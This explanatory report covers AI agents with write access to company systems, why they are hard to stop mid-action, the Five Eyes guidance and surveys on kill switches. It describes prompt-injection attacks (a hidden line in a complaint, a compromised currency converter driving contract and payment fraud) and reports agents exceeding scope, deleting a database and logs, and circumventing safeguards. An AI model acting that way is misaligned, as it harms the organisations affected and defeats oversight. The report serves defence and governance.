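# AI agents with write access to company systems, and why they are hard to stop mid-action

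## How an AI agent gets write access and what happens when it acts

An AI agent is a language model together with software that runs it in a loop and carries out the actions it chooses. The model produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions on other systems, such as sending an email, editing a file, changing a customer's record, making a payment or running a command on a server. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses the word only for systems in which the model controls the order of the work, so a program that asks a model to classify a message and then follows fixed rules does not qualify. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can decide and act "with limited human supervision"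 to reach complex goals.

Write access is permission to change something outside the agent. Companies grant it because an agent that can only look things up leaves the rest of the job to a person. It also makes mistakes more harmful. If a chatbot misreads a complaint, it gives a poor answer, but an agent may pay the wrong customer and keep paying wrong customers until somebody stops it. Stopping it is hard because each action passes through several systems before it takes effect, and a stop order may reach those systems late or not at all.

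### One refund from start to finish

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a €40 refund. The agent has to issue the refund, update the customer's record and email a confirmation.

The developer has given the model a list of tools, which are functions that the surrounding software can run. Each tool has a name and a description of the information it needs. The model reads the complaint and produces a tool call, a structured request that names the refund tool and fills in the order number and the amount. This request does not itself move any money. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software reads the request, runs the matching code, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may then request another tool, and the loop normally ends when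 it replies without a tool call. The software can also pause before running the code until a person accepts or rejects the action. This pause is called an approval gate, and it does not always block everything it appears to block.

Next the software sends the payment company a request with a credential, usually an access token. An access token is a string of characters that lets its holder use a system within stated limits, often for a fixed time. The model does not need to handle the token. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that agents work through interfaces that translate the model's request into an operation and often hold the credentials for it. The payment system checks that the token is genuine and allows refunds. It cannot check whether the customer deserves the money, because nothing in the request describes the kettle.

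If the checks succeed, the payment system accepts the request and makes the refund. The effect (the change in the outside world, as distinct from the request for it) has now passed its commit point. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places that point where the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself, such as when it hands off an email for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment. The shop's software can drop the request before then, but afterwards it can only request a new action to offset the old one.

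The result goes back to the model, which requests the change to the customer's record and then the email. Each of these has its own commit point in a different system. The shop can correct the record later, but it cannot recall the email. If the agent is stopped just after the refund, the customer has been repaid but the record shows no repayment. The payment company's reply can also get lost. The software then has no confirmation that the refund happened, and a retry could issue it twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this problem with a purchase that times out.

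### How read access shades into write access

Looking up the kettle order is a read, and refunding it is a write. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) similarly divides 177,436 publicly available agent tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside systems. Action tools' estimated share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate is based on downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. Software development also accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the figures are weak evidence about customer service. Still, the growth came largely from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, and nobody can list in advance every write such a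 tool allows.

A database tool's name may not reveal whether an agent can use it to change data. The database company Supabase offers a tool called execute_sql, which runs whatever the model writes in SQL, the standard language for databases. SQL can both retrieve data ("show this customer's orders") and change it ("delete this customer's orders"). Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which runs each query as a database user that can only read, but whoever sets up the connection has to request it. Exasol's *Security and guardrails* warns that Exasol's equivalent server filters nothing, so whether the assistant can only read or also write depends on the permissions of the database user whose credentials it received. If the shop's agent looks up orders through a tool of this kind, the permissions of the account behind the tool determine whether the agent can also delete them.

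An agent's software may skip the confirmation step for a tool labeled "read-only." The Model Context Protocol project (2026), which maintains the standard for these labels, calls them all hints. Nothing enforces them, so a dishonest provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The standard treats unlabeled tools as potentially destructive by default, though programs differ in how strictly they follow that default.

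Tools that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Reading a customer's address changes nothing, and emailing a customer is routine. But an agent that can do both can email one customer's address to another without changing the shop's database.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

An agent acts with whatever authority its credential carries. The quickest way to give it a credential is to let it use an employee's login. It can then do everything the employee can, and any refund it issues appears in the payment provider's log under the employee's name. A shared service account, which several programs use, has permissions broad enough for all of them, and shutting it off interrupts them all. A company could instead give the agent its own identity, with separate permissions and log entries.

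An agent may also gain authority that nobody meant to give it. If it can read files, it may find a token that somebody left in one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed key works for anyone who has it, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program. A review of the permissions that the shop gave its agent would miss a key found this way.

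Many companies mix these arrangements. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey of organisations for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 52% said their agents acted under the identity of an application or workload (a running program), 43% used shared or generic service accounts, 36% gave agents a dedicated identity and 31% let them operate under a person's login. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 12% were unsure. The survey's sponsor sells access management for agents and so benefits from alarming results, but this question covered only current practice. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey found that agents most commonly logged in with fixed keys, passwords and shared service accounts.

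Least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, limits all this by giving an account only the permissions its task needs. The refund agent, for example, might be allowed to refund up to €100 on existing orders, change one field of the customer's record, and email only the customer who complained.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because the agent chooses its own route to the goal. Booth and colleagues asked the public how an organisation can establish least privilege when it cannot fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project has since released a summary of the comments and still invites more. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should also cover the agent's choice of route. The refund agent could check the price of the kettle by reading one order or by exporting the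 whole order table. The export needs broad read access, so limiting the agent's permissions to what that plan needs would remove nothing, even though the job could be done by reading one order.

A credential can also leave out limits that the policy contains. In an example from the same paper, a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would also deliver the summary to Bob.

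A standing permission also stays in force between tasks, so the refund agent could issue refunds with no complaint waiting. Surapani and colleagues favour issuing authority only when a specific action requires it, and narrowing it each time it is passed on. Agents often pass authority on, since an agent can start a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job. A sub-agent that drafts the confirmation email does not need to move money, but it can if the main agent passes on its own token. Even when each agent's permissions are narrow, their combined actions can exceed what the task requires. Zhou and Zhang describe two purchasing agents that may each buy one item for a task that calls for one item in total, so together they can buy two while each stays within its limit.

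### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. For example, a customer's complaint about a kettle might contain a line in white text asking for the last fifty customers' addresses.

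The attacker needs no password for this. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as an authorisation failure, in which the agent acts on outside text with the authority of the person it serves. The mail system receives a permitted request with a valid token, so it accepts the request.

The developer Simon Willison named three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The shop's agent has all three because its routine work is to read customer records, open mail from strangers and answer it. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool that runs code. Each came from an ordinary set of connections, so the project attributes the risk to the whole session rather than to any one tool.

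OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends isolating untrusted text and passing on only specific, structured pieces of it, which it says greatly reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not fully remove it. An injected instruction that gets through can do only what the agent's tools and credentials permit, so least privilege limits the harm from injection as well as from the agent's own errors.

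### Where a stop can act, and how many writes come first

Someone who wants to halt the refund agent can act in four places:

- In the conversation, a person can tell the model to stop, which works only if the software passes the message on and the model complies.
- In the running program, an operator can end the process that drives the loop, which prevents new tool calls but leaves requests already sent.
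- At the credential, an administrator can revoke the token, so that systems which check for the revocation refuse later requests.
- In the target system, its owner can block the account or freeze refunds, including any refund that has not yet passed its commit point.

None of them takes effect at the moment the fault begins. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, estimates the exposure from a revoked credential by multiplying the agent's speed by the time for which the credential goes on working. Over 60 seconds, at the human pace of about one request a second, that comes to 60 unauthorised operations. At 10,000 a second it comes to 600,000. Somebody first has to notice the fault and decide to act, however, and some work may already be waiting in a queue. A fuller estimate of the writes made before a stop takes hold is:

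N = r × (detection time + decision time + propagation time) + q

Here r is the number of writes per minute. Detection time runs from the first unwanted write until somebody notices, decision time from then until somebody gives the order to stop, and propagation time from the order until it takes effect, all in minutes. q is the number of writes already queued, assuming these will go ahead.

In an illustrative case, an agent makes 60 writes a minute and has 20 more in the queue. Detecting the fault takes five minutes, deciding takes two, and the stop order takes one to spread, so N is 60 × 8 + 20, or 500. At three writes per refund, that is about 167 customers. Detection accounts for 300 of the 500 writes, and an instant kill switch would prevent only 60. If the three steps take three hours in total, perhaps because the fault begins at night, N rises to 60 × 180 + 20, or 10,820.

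The estimate assumes a steady rate and a single agent, so ten agents with the same fault would multiply it by ten. It also measures the number of writes, not their severity. Five hundred duplicate notes on customer records might take the shop an afternoon to tidy, while one SQL command that deletes the customer table counts as a single write.

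## The procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance and what its permissions expose

The harm an agent does before someone stops it depends on how many writes it makes and on what its permissions let each write change. On 1 May 2026, six government cyber security agencies published non-binding joint guidance on the subject, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the United States, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries form the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance.

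The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical organisation whose purchasing agent comes under an attacker's control. The example shows how the attacker could use a few convenient permissions to commit fraud, but it is not evidence of how often such attacks happen.

### How the attacker takes over

The organisation in the example uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers on its own. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract store, including the ability to approve payments and edit contracts. The organisation reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.

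Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does. Its influence grows even though no administrator has granted it new permissions. For instance, if it marks an invoice as approved, an agent that schedules payments may accept the approval without checking it.

An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses, which might be a currency converter. The agencies do not explain how control passes from the tool to the agent, but they warn elsewhere in the guidance that a tool can send instructions back to the model. The converter could return an exchange rate and an instruction to amend a contract. This step is possible because the tool has permission to put text in front of the model.

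The attacker can now use the agent's privileges. With carefully worded requests, the attacker can get the agent to change contracts through its write access to the contract store and approve payments through its access to the financial systems. An ordinary user could do neither. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them.

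None of these actions triggers an alert, because approving payments is the agent's normal work and the logs record each action under its trusted identity. The logs correctly identify the agent but do not show that an outsider prompted it. The fraud therefore continues longer before anyone thinks to stop the agent, and detection time was already the largest part of the delay in the refund example.

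Because the agent can both approve payments and edit contracts, it can alter a contract to fit a suspicious payment. If it could only approve payments, an auditor could compare the payment with the contract and find the mismatch. The agencies recommend separating duties among agents, for example by having one that only reads and another that carries out actions.

### What email, record and database permissions expose

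Permission to send email lets the procurement agent write in the organisation's name. Suppliers see a genuine address because its messages come from the organisation's mail system. An attacker who controls the agent could tell a supplier to deliver goods somewhere else, or ask the accounts department to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The agent can also attach a confidential contract to an email and send it to anyone.

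An agent may be able to send email even if its job is only to read it. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, describes an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail. The developer chooses a ready-made mail tool that can also send messages, and a malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that can only read mail, using a login that permits only reading, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message. A limit on the number of messages would only reduce the damage. The procurement agent needs a tool that can send mail because it has to write to suppliers, but the organisation could still restrict whom it writes to.

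Permission to modify records allows fraud that takes effect later. For example, the procurement agent could replace the bank account number in a supplier's record with an attacker's. No money would move until the payment system used that record to pay a genuine invoice, perhaps weeks later. Stopping the agent in the meantime would not prevent the payment unless someone also found and corrected the record.

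An agent can corrupt records even without an attacker. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes an assistant asked to update one customer's contact details. A careless or malicious prompt could lead it to update the wrong record, export more data than intended or send sensitive details outside the organisation.

In another of the Five Eyes scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group authorized to give such orders. Installing patches does not require permission to delete logs, and the deletion removes evidence that investigators would need. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

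An agent with permission to query a database can leak information much faster than by reading contracts one at a time, because a single query can return every supplier's prices and bank details. Counting unwanted writes would not detect this, because the query changes nothing in the database. No one can undo the leak once the data has left the organisation.

The query tool may also be able to change data if its account has write access, as with the shop's order lookup. For an agent that recommends products, OWASP advises an account that can read the products table and nothing else. The database then enforces the limit, whatever query the model sends. OWASP also warns against tools that serve one user through an account with access to everybody's files. With such an account, an agent reading one employee's documents could be tricked into opening another's.

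There is less evidence about how often these failures occur than about how they could occur. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that practitioners had again put prompt injection first in OWASP's list of risks, despite relatively few recorded incidents. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, came third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity supports the project and has a commercial interest in the subject, but his remark suggests that excessive permissions cause problems in practice.

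### The five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. The procurement agent illustrates privilege risks, which arise when an agent has more access than its work requires. The other four are:

- Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets up the system. In the agencies' scenario, a customer support agent uses a scheduling component whose privileges nobody reviewed properly. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions made earlier instead of checking each request. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.
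- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in ways its developers did not intend or when somebody manipulates it, as with the patching agent. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. Several agents might pass unclear tasks back and forth until they strain the system, then accept one another's invented results as true. In the agencies' scenario, one of them finally selects a malicious tool, which compromises another agent and gains access to sensitive data.
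- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out why something happened. If several agents together approve a payment wrongly, each may have made only part of the decision, with its own incomplete log.

The categories overlap. Besides excessive access, the procurement example includes a one-time permission check, a compromised tool and misleading logs, which belong to three other categories. This is one reason the agencies advise overlapping layers of security.

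### What the agencies recommend

The guidance's advice on privileges begins with least privilege, which means giving agents only the access they need. In the notice announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) likewise advised against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Under the guidance, credentials should expire when a job is complete, and a central service should check the agent's identity and authority for each request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

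These measures would have narrowed the attacker's options in the procurement example, but they might not have stopped the fraud. The agent's job is to approve payments, so a check on its permissions alone would let a fraudulent approval through. The check would also have to cover the payment itself, for example whether the supplier's bank details had just changed.

A stricter rule is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends this in the NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, drawing on a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the procurement agent reads a supplier's email, it could do only what the supplier may do, so it could submit an invoice but not approve one.

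The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, since attackers can more easily steal keys that several agents share or that never change. They also say the organisation should keep a registry of trusted agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. Separate identities alone would not have exposed the procurement fraud, because the agent's identity was genuine. The agencies therefore also recommend logging prompts, tool calls and decisions, which could help an investigator trace an unusual payment back to the compromised tool.

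The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say people should approve actions where "the cost of error is high", such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. An agent had deleted the database of a company called PocketOS in April 2026. The agencies say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They advise making that decision by classifying actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and whether anyone can reverse them.

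The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by other agents may be a weak check, because in the procurement example the other agents trusted the compromised one and might have approved its payments too. Human approval is also limited, since the agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

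The guidance also calls for incremental deployment, in which an organisation gives the agent restricted access at first, expands it as the agent proves reliable, and reduces it after failures. Each expansion is a chance to review permissions, which the organisation in the example never did after the first day. In a summary of the guidance that New Business republished, the NCSC adds that before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should settle who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The people responsible should also have the power and the incentive to intervene, because an employee who fears blame for halting purchases may hesitate while the agent keeps paying.

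The NCSC issued further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Formal guidance will later replace this interim advice, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice tells organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because an agent may get around them. It also says organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and its connection to the model, although requests already sent may still go through.

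### Whether low-risk tasks are enough

The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Approving payments and editing contracts hardly fit that description. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian edition of the guidance, still contained the recommendation after a September revision.

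The agencies set no threshold for low risk, and the recommendation fits poorly with their detailed controls for high-stakes actions. They also acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The mismatch arises partly because an agent can drift beyond its original task. The agencies call for human oversight partly to keep agents approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by themselves.

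Limiting agents in this way may make them much less useful. CyberArk's *Illusion of control* argues that banning high-risk tasks and requiring approval for access to sensitive data reduces agents to safe, routine queries and eliminates most of their business value. CyberArk sells identity security, so it has an interest in companies choosing technical controls over bans. Even so, approvals can use up the staff time an agent is meant to save. If the procurement agent handles 400 payments a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, approving them all would take more than 13 hours of work a day.

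The agencies accept that caution has drawbacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC expects significant benefits from agents, particularly on repetitive, well-understood, low-risk tasks. For other tasks, it asks whether an organisation needs AI at all, or could instead simplify the process, drop it or automate it more safely.

The limit exists mainly because nobody can yet reliably show that an agent is safe enough to go beyond it. The agencies point out that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests, and that these tests only partly capture real working conditions. Greater autonomy also makes any mistake in an agent's design or permissions more damaging. An organisation that gives an agent important work therefore takes a risk it cannot measure well.

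The agencies present the limit as temporary, to apply until security practices, tests and standards mature. David C's analysis of prompt injection gives reason to doubt that the limit can be lifted entirely. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by making the database treat outside text strictly as data, but a language model has no such separation between instructions and data. He therefore considers models "inherently confusable" and suggests that they may be a poor fit for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. If he is right, better tests will show the risk more clearly but will not remove it.

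Ordinary software around the model can still make a risky task safer. The payment system could refuse any payment above a fixed amount, and hold payments to new suppliers or changed bank accounts until a person approves them. If 20 of the 400 daily payments were held, checking them would take 40 minutes. The organisation would keep most of the time the agent saves, and an attacker would have much less to gain from the agent. These controls address part of CyberArk's objection, but they work only where simple rules can identify the dangerous cases.

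The guidance closes by advising organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The organisation in the example did the opposite when it granted broad access to reduce friction. Containment would have kept a compromised currency converter from reaching the payment system. Resilience would have let staff continue purchasing by hand while the agent was off. Reversibility is harder to provide for every action, because the organisation could restore an altered contract from an earlier version but might never recover a payment. If staff have time to check only the contract change or the payment, they should check the payment before it goes out.

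## What organisations report about their agents and their ability to stop them

The Five Eyes guidance and the NCSC's later advice call on organisations to limit what their agents can change, keep a registry of those agents and be able to stop them. Almost all the evidence on how many organisations do this comes from surveys, and most of the sponsors sell products that would address the shortcomings reported in the surveys.

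Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells software for protecting applications and controlling agents. Mascellino (2026) reported the results in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?* uses figures from a survey of 225 leaders and comes from Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling access to sensitive data. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) draws on responses from 1,253 security and IT professionals and was supported by Netskope, a network security company.

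The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) is based on a survey of 418 professionals. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write its questions. Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (October 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Lagonsin's *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (2026) attributes that survey to Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated parts.

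Other surveys reached different kinds of people. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors, security staff and related occupations, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a survey of 230 US bankers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. WRITER, which sells a platform for building agents, surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 other employees for *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The market research firm IDC published two figures in *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) but did not describe the sample or the question asked.

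| Survey | Respondents | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence, in Mascellino | 202 technology and security leaders | Has an agent acted outside its intended scope? | 65% yes: 29% with measurable impact, 36% a near miss |
| The same | The same | How fast could you detect and contain such an action? | 32.2% within minutes, automatically; 54.5% within hours, with manual work |
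| Kiteworks | 225 leaders | Which controls over agents do you have? | 60% have no kill switch; 63% have no limits on purpose |
| Netskope, in Cybersecurity Insiders | 1,253 security and IT professionals | Can you prevent a risky AI action before it happens? | 9% yes; 24% partially; 35% would see it only in logs; 32% cannot see agent actions |
| Illumio, in Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Does AI now act where it needed approval a year ago? | 70% yes |
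| Token Security, in Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | In the past year, have you had an agent incident, or found an unknown agent? | 65% had an incident; 82% found an unknown agent |
| WRITER | 1,200 executives | Could you immediately "pull the plug" on a rogue agent? | 35% no |
| IDC | Not stated | Not stated | 35% cannot shut down a rogue agent; 60% lack basic containment |
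| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals | How quickly could you halt an AI system in a security incident? | 56% don't know; 32% within an hour; 7% longer |
| Wolters Kluwer, in American Banker | 230 US bankers | In which area of AI risk is your bank least prepared? | 34% kill switches; 38% reporting failures to regulators |

### What agents may change, and who approves it

Many organisations give AI write access, including to some sensitive systems. In a Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 53% of respondents said their AI tools or agents could write to productivity and collaboration software, 40% to email, 27% to customer data platforms, 25% to code repositories and 13% to cloud infrastructure, while 29% said their AI could only read. 8% named identity providers, the systems that create accounts and decide what each account may do. An agent with that access could create new accounts and widen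 its own permissions. Because the question covered AI tools as well as agents, the figures may count assistants that save draft emails alongside agents that answer customers by themselves.

Illumio found that 70% of organisations let AI act where it needed approval a year earlier. This figure is harder to interpret because an organisation could answer yes after permitting a single new action, whether closing duplicate support tickets or restarting servers. Far fewer respondents were comfortable with AI taking specific high-stakes actions without supervision. According to Lagonsin, 29% accepted it deploying code changes and 26% accepted it granting or revoking access.

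A survey of 3,600 managers by the research company Vanson Bourne, reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), has a similar problem. More than half said their teams' AI could either act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. That description would fit both a refund agent with a €100 limit and an agent with no limit.

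Many organisations keep people involved. In ISACA's poll, 36% said people approve most AI actions before they happen, 26% that people review some of them afterwards and 11% that people step in only after an alert, while 20% didn't know. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% let agents work alone on low-risk tasks but require human review for riskier ones, 24% keep a person involved in most tasks and 13% run agents fully autonomously. The most common arrangement resembles the one the Five Eyes agencies recommend, although each organisation decides which tasks are low-risk.

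### Unknown agents and incomplete records

A company cannot plan how to stop an agent it does not know about. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. The Alliance claims in its headline that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents now, but this finding does not establish that. Some of them may have found and registered every agent by the time they answered, and some of the other 18% may not have looked.

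Mascellino reports EMA's finding that 47% of organisations lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. TechInformed is more specific, saying they lacked an automated, centralised inventory of all the agents operating across the organisation. By that standard, a firm that accurately tracked its six agents in a spreadsheet would count as lacking an inventory. A spreadsheet would be much less useful to a company with 18,000 agents, the number one company found it had.

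Even a complete list of an organisation's agents may not show who to contact when one goes wrong. In an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

Estimates of visibility range from 6% to 84%, largely because the survey questions differed in how much visibility they required. Only 6% of Cybersecurity Insiders' respondents said they could see all AI activity, including prompts, uploads and the traffic between agents and tools. The data security company Rubrik asked more than 1,600 leaders about the agents in their environments, and 23% reported full visibility. Rubrik considers that figure likely to be too high, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. Among Illumio's respondents, 84% reported visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but the question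 did not require full visibility.

In EMA's survey, 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of a specific agent's actions over the previous 30 days. Anyone investigating a fraud like the one in the Five Eyes example would need that record.

### Why the "cannot stop" figures differ

Headlines report that 35%, 60%, 72% or 91% of organisations cannot stop an agent. Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts as stopping. Suppose the shop's refund agent has no approval gate, but an engineer can end its program within ten minutes of a phone call. The shop would be in Cybersecurity Insiders' 91%, because it could not prevent a wrong refund. It would not be in EMA's 32.2%, because its containment is not automatic. ISACA would count it among the 32% who can halt an AI system within an hour. An executive answering WRITER's survey could say yes or no, depending on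 whether they considered ten minutes to be "immediately".

The summary of the Cybersecurity Insiders report states that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. That figure includes every respondent who did not claim full prevention, even the 24% who could block some risky actions but not all. A third of respondents could therefore prevent at least some risky actions. Partial prevention may be deliberate, since a company might require approval before an agent deletes a code repository but not before it drafts a meeting note.

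EMA's question combines how fast an organisation responds with whether the response is automatic. According to TechInformed, the 54.5% could detect an out-of-scope action within hours but needed manual steps to contain it. We can't tell from this how long those steps take, and they might add minutes or days. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 11% of respondents said that when an agent exceeds its scope they block the action automatically, while 38% said they require human approval and 24% said they log it.

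In a survey by the security company Trellix, 600 chief information security officers estimated that it takes about seven hours to detect an incident involving an insider and another eight to respond (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). At its illustrative pace of 60 writes a minute, the refund agent could make 25,200 writes in the seven hours before detection. But the estimates cover all insider incidents, most of which were caused by people, so they may not describe agents well.

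In Kiteworks' survey, 60% of organisations had no kill switch, which Kiteworks defines as the ability to terminate a misbehaving agent. Its security chief, Frank Balonis, made a weaker claim in TechInformed, where he said six in ten cannot terminate one "quickly". The 60% includes the 34% that planned to add a kill switch, which leaves about 26% that neither had one nor planned one.

Some of the 60% may also have had no working agent to stop. The Nexus Guard reports in *63% of Organizations Cannot Stop Their Own AI Agents* that all of Kiteworks' respondents had agents on their roadmap, but only "more than half" had any in production. If exactly half had agents in production, and every organisation without them lacked a kill switch, those without agents would account for 50 of the 60 percentage points. Only a fifth of the organisations running agents would then lack a kill switch. This is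 an extreme case, but the published figures do not rule out something close to it.

Survey results also depend on who answers. WRITER says it drew its respondents equally from human resources, finance, legal, marketing, sales and customer-facing departments. A finance director may not know how quickly the IT department could revoke an agent's token. ISACA's respondents had more relevant jobs, yet 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system. Among the 39% who gave a time, about four in five said an hour or less. Organisations look helpless or well prepared depending on whether a report quotes only the 56% or only the respondents who gave a time.

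In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. This result is more informative than a "don't know" from an auditor, which may mean only that a colleague has the answer. If nobody has written down who can order a shutdown or override, staff will have to find out during the incident.

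The surveys cover different technologies. ISACA asked about AI systems and Wolters Kluwer about AI models, and both terms include software that takes no actions. A bank can stop a model that scores loan applications by switching it off, but an agent may already have sent requests to other systems by then. The definition of an agent also seems to vary between surveys. In WRITER's survey, 97% of executives said their company had deployed agents in the past year, whereas 38% of respondents to a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, had fully or partially adopted agentic AI, according to ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management*.

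Wolters Kluwer asked bankers to choose the area in which their bank was least prepared, and 34% chose kill switches while 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's headline adds the two together. The share of banks without a kill switch could be lower or higher than 34%, because some banks that chose kill switches may have one they consider weak, and some that chose reporting may also lack one.

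IDC's two figures may not be new evidence. They appear in a September 2026 blog post by its content marketing director, who attributes them to IDC research. WRITER had published the same 35% in April, and Kiteworks had published the same 60% before that. In May, *The 35% Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026) paired the two figures, describing organisations that cannot shut down a rogue agent "once it's deployed" and others that lack basic containment controls. IDC's post uses almost the same words. IDC may have obtained matching results independently, but the post doesn't describe a sample or give the survey question, so its figures can't confirm the earlier surveys.

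In a survey by the communications company Sinch, 74% of large enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI agent after deploying it, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. This suggests that companies can often end an agent's deployment. However, a planned withdrawal is much easier than halting an agent partway through a batch of payments, so many companies may still be unable to stop an agent mid-action.

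### Confidence and practice within one sample

Comparing answers from the same respondents avoids many of these difficulties. In EMA's survey of 202 respondents, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they applied least privilege to new agents. Even if all of that 32.7% were confident, another 61% of the sample, or about 124 respondents, were confident but did not report following the practice that would best justify it.

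Some respondents may have had another reason for confidence. The question about practice asked what access a new agent receives, and an organisation can start with broad permissions and remove the unnecessary ones later. Of the respondents, 38% granted broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His company profits when organisations restrict agents sooner, but the Five Eyes agencies' procurement example includes the same delay. Only 34% of EMA's respondents checked an agent's authority when it attempted a specific action, so in most organisations an unnecessary permission would keep working until someone noticed it.

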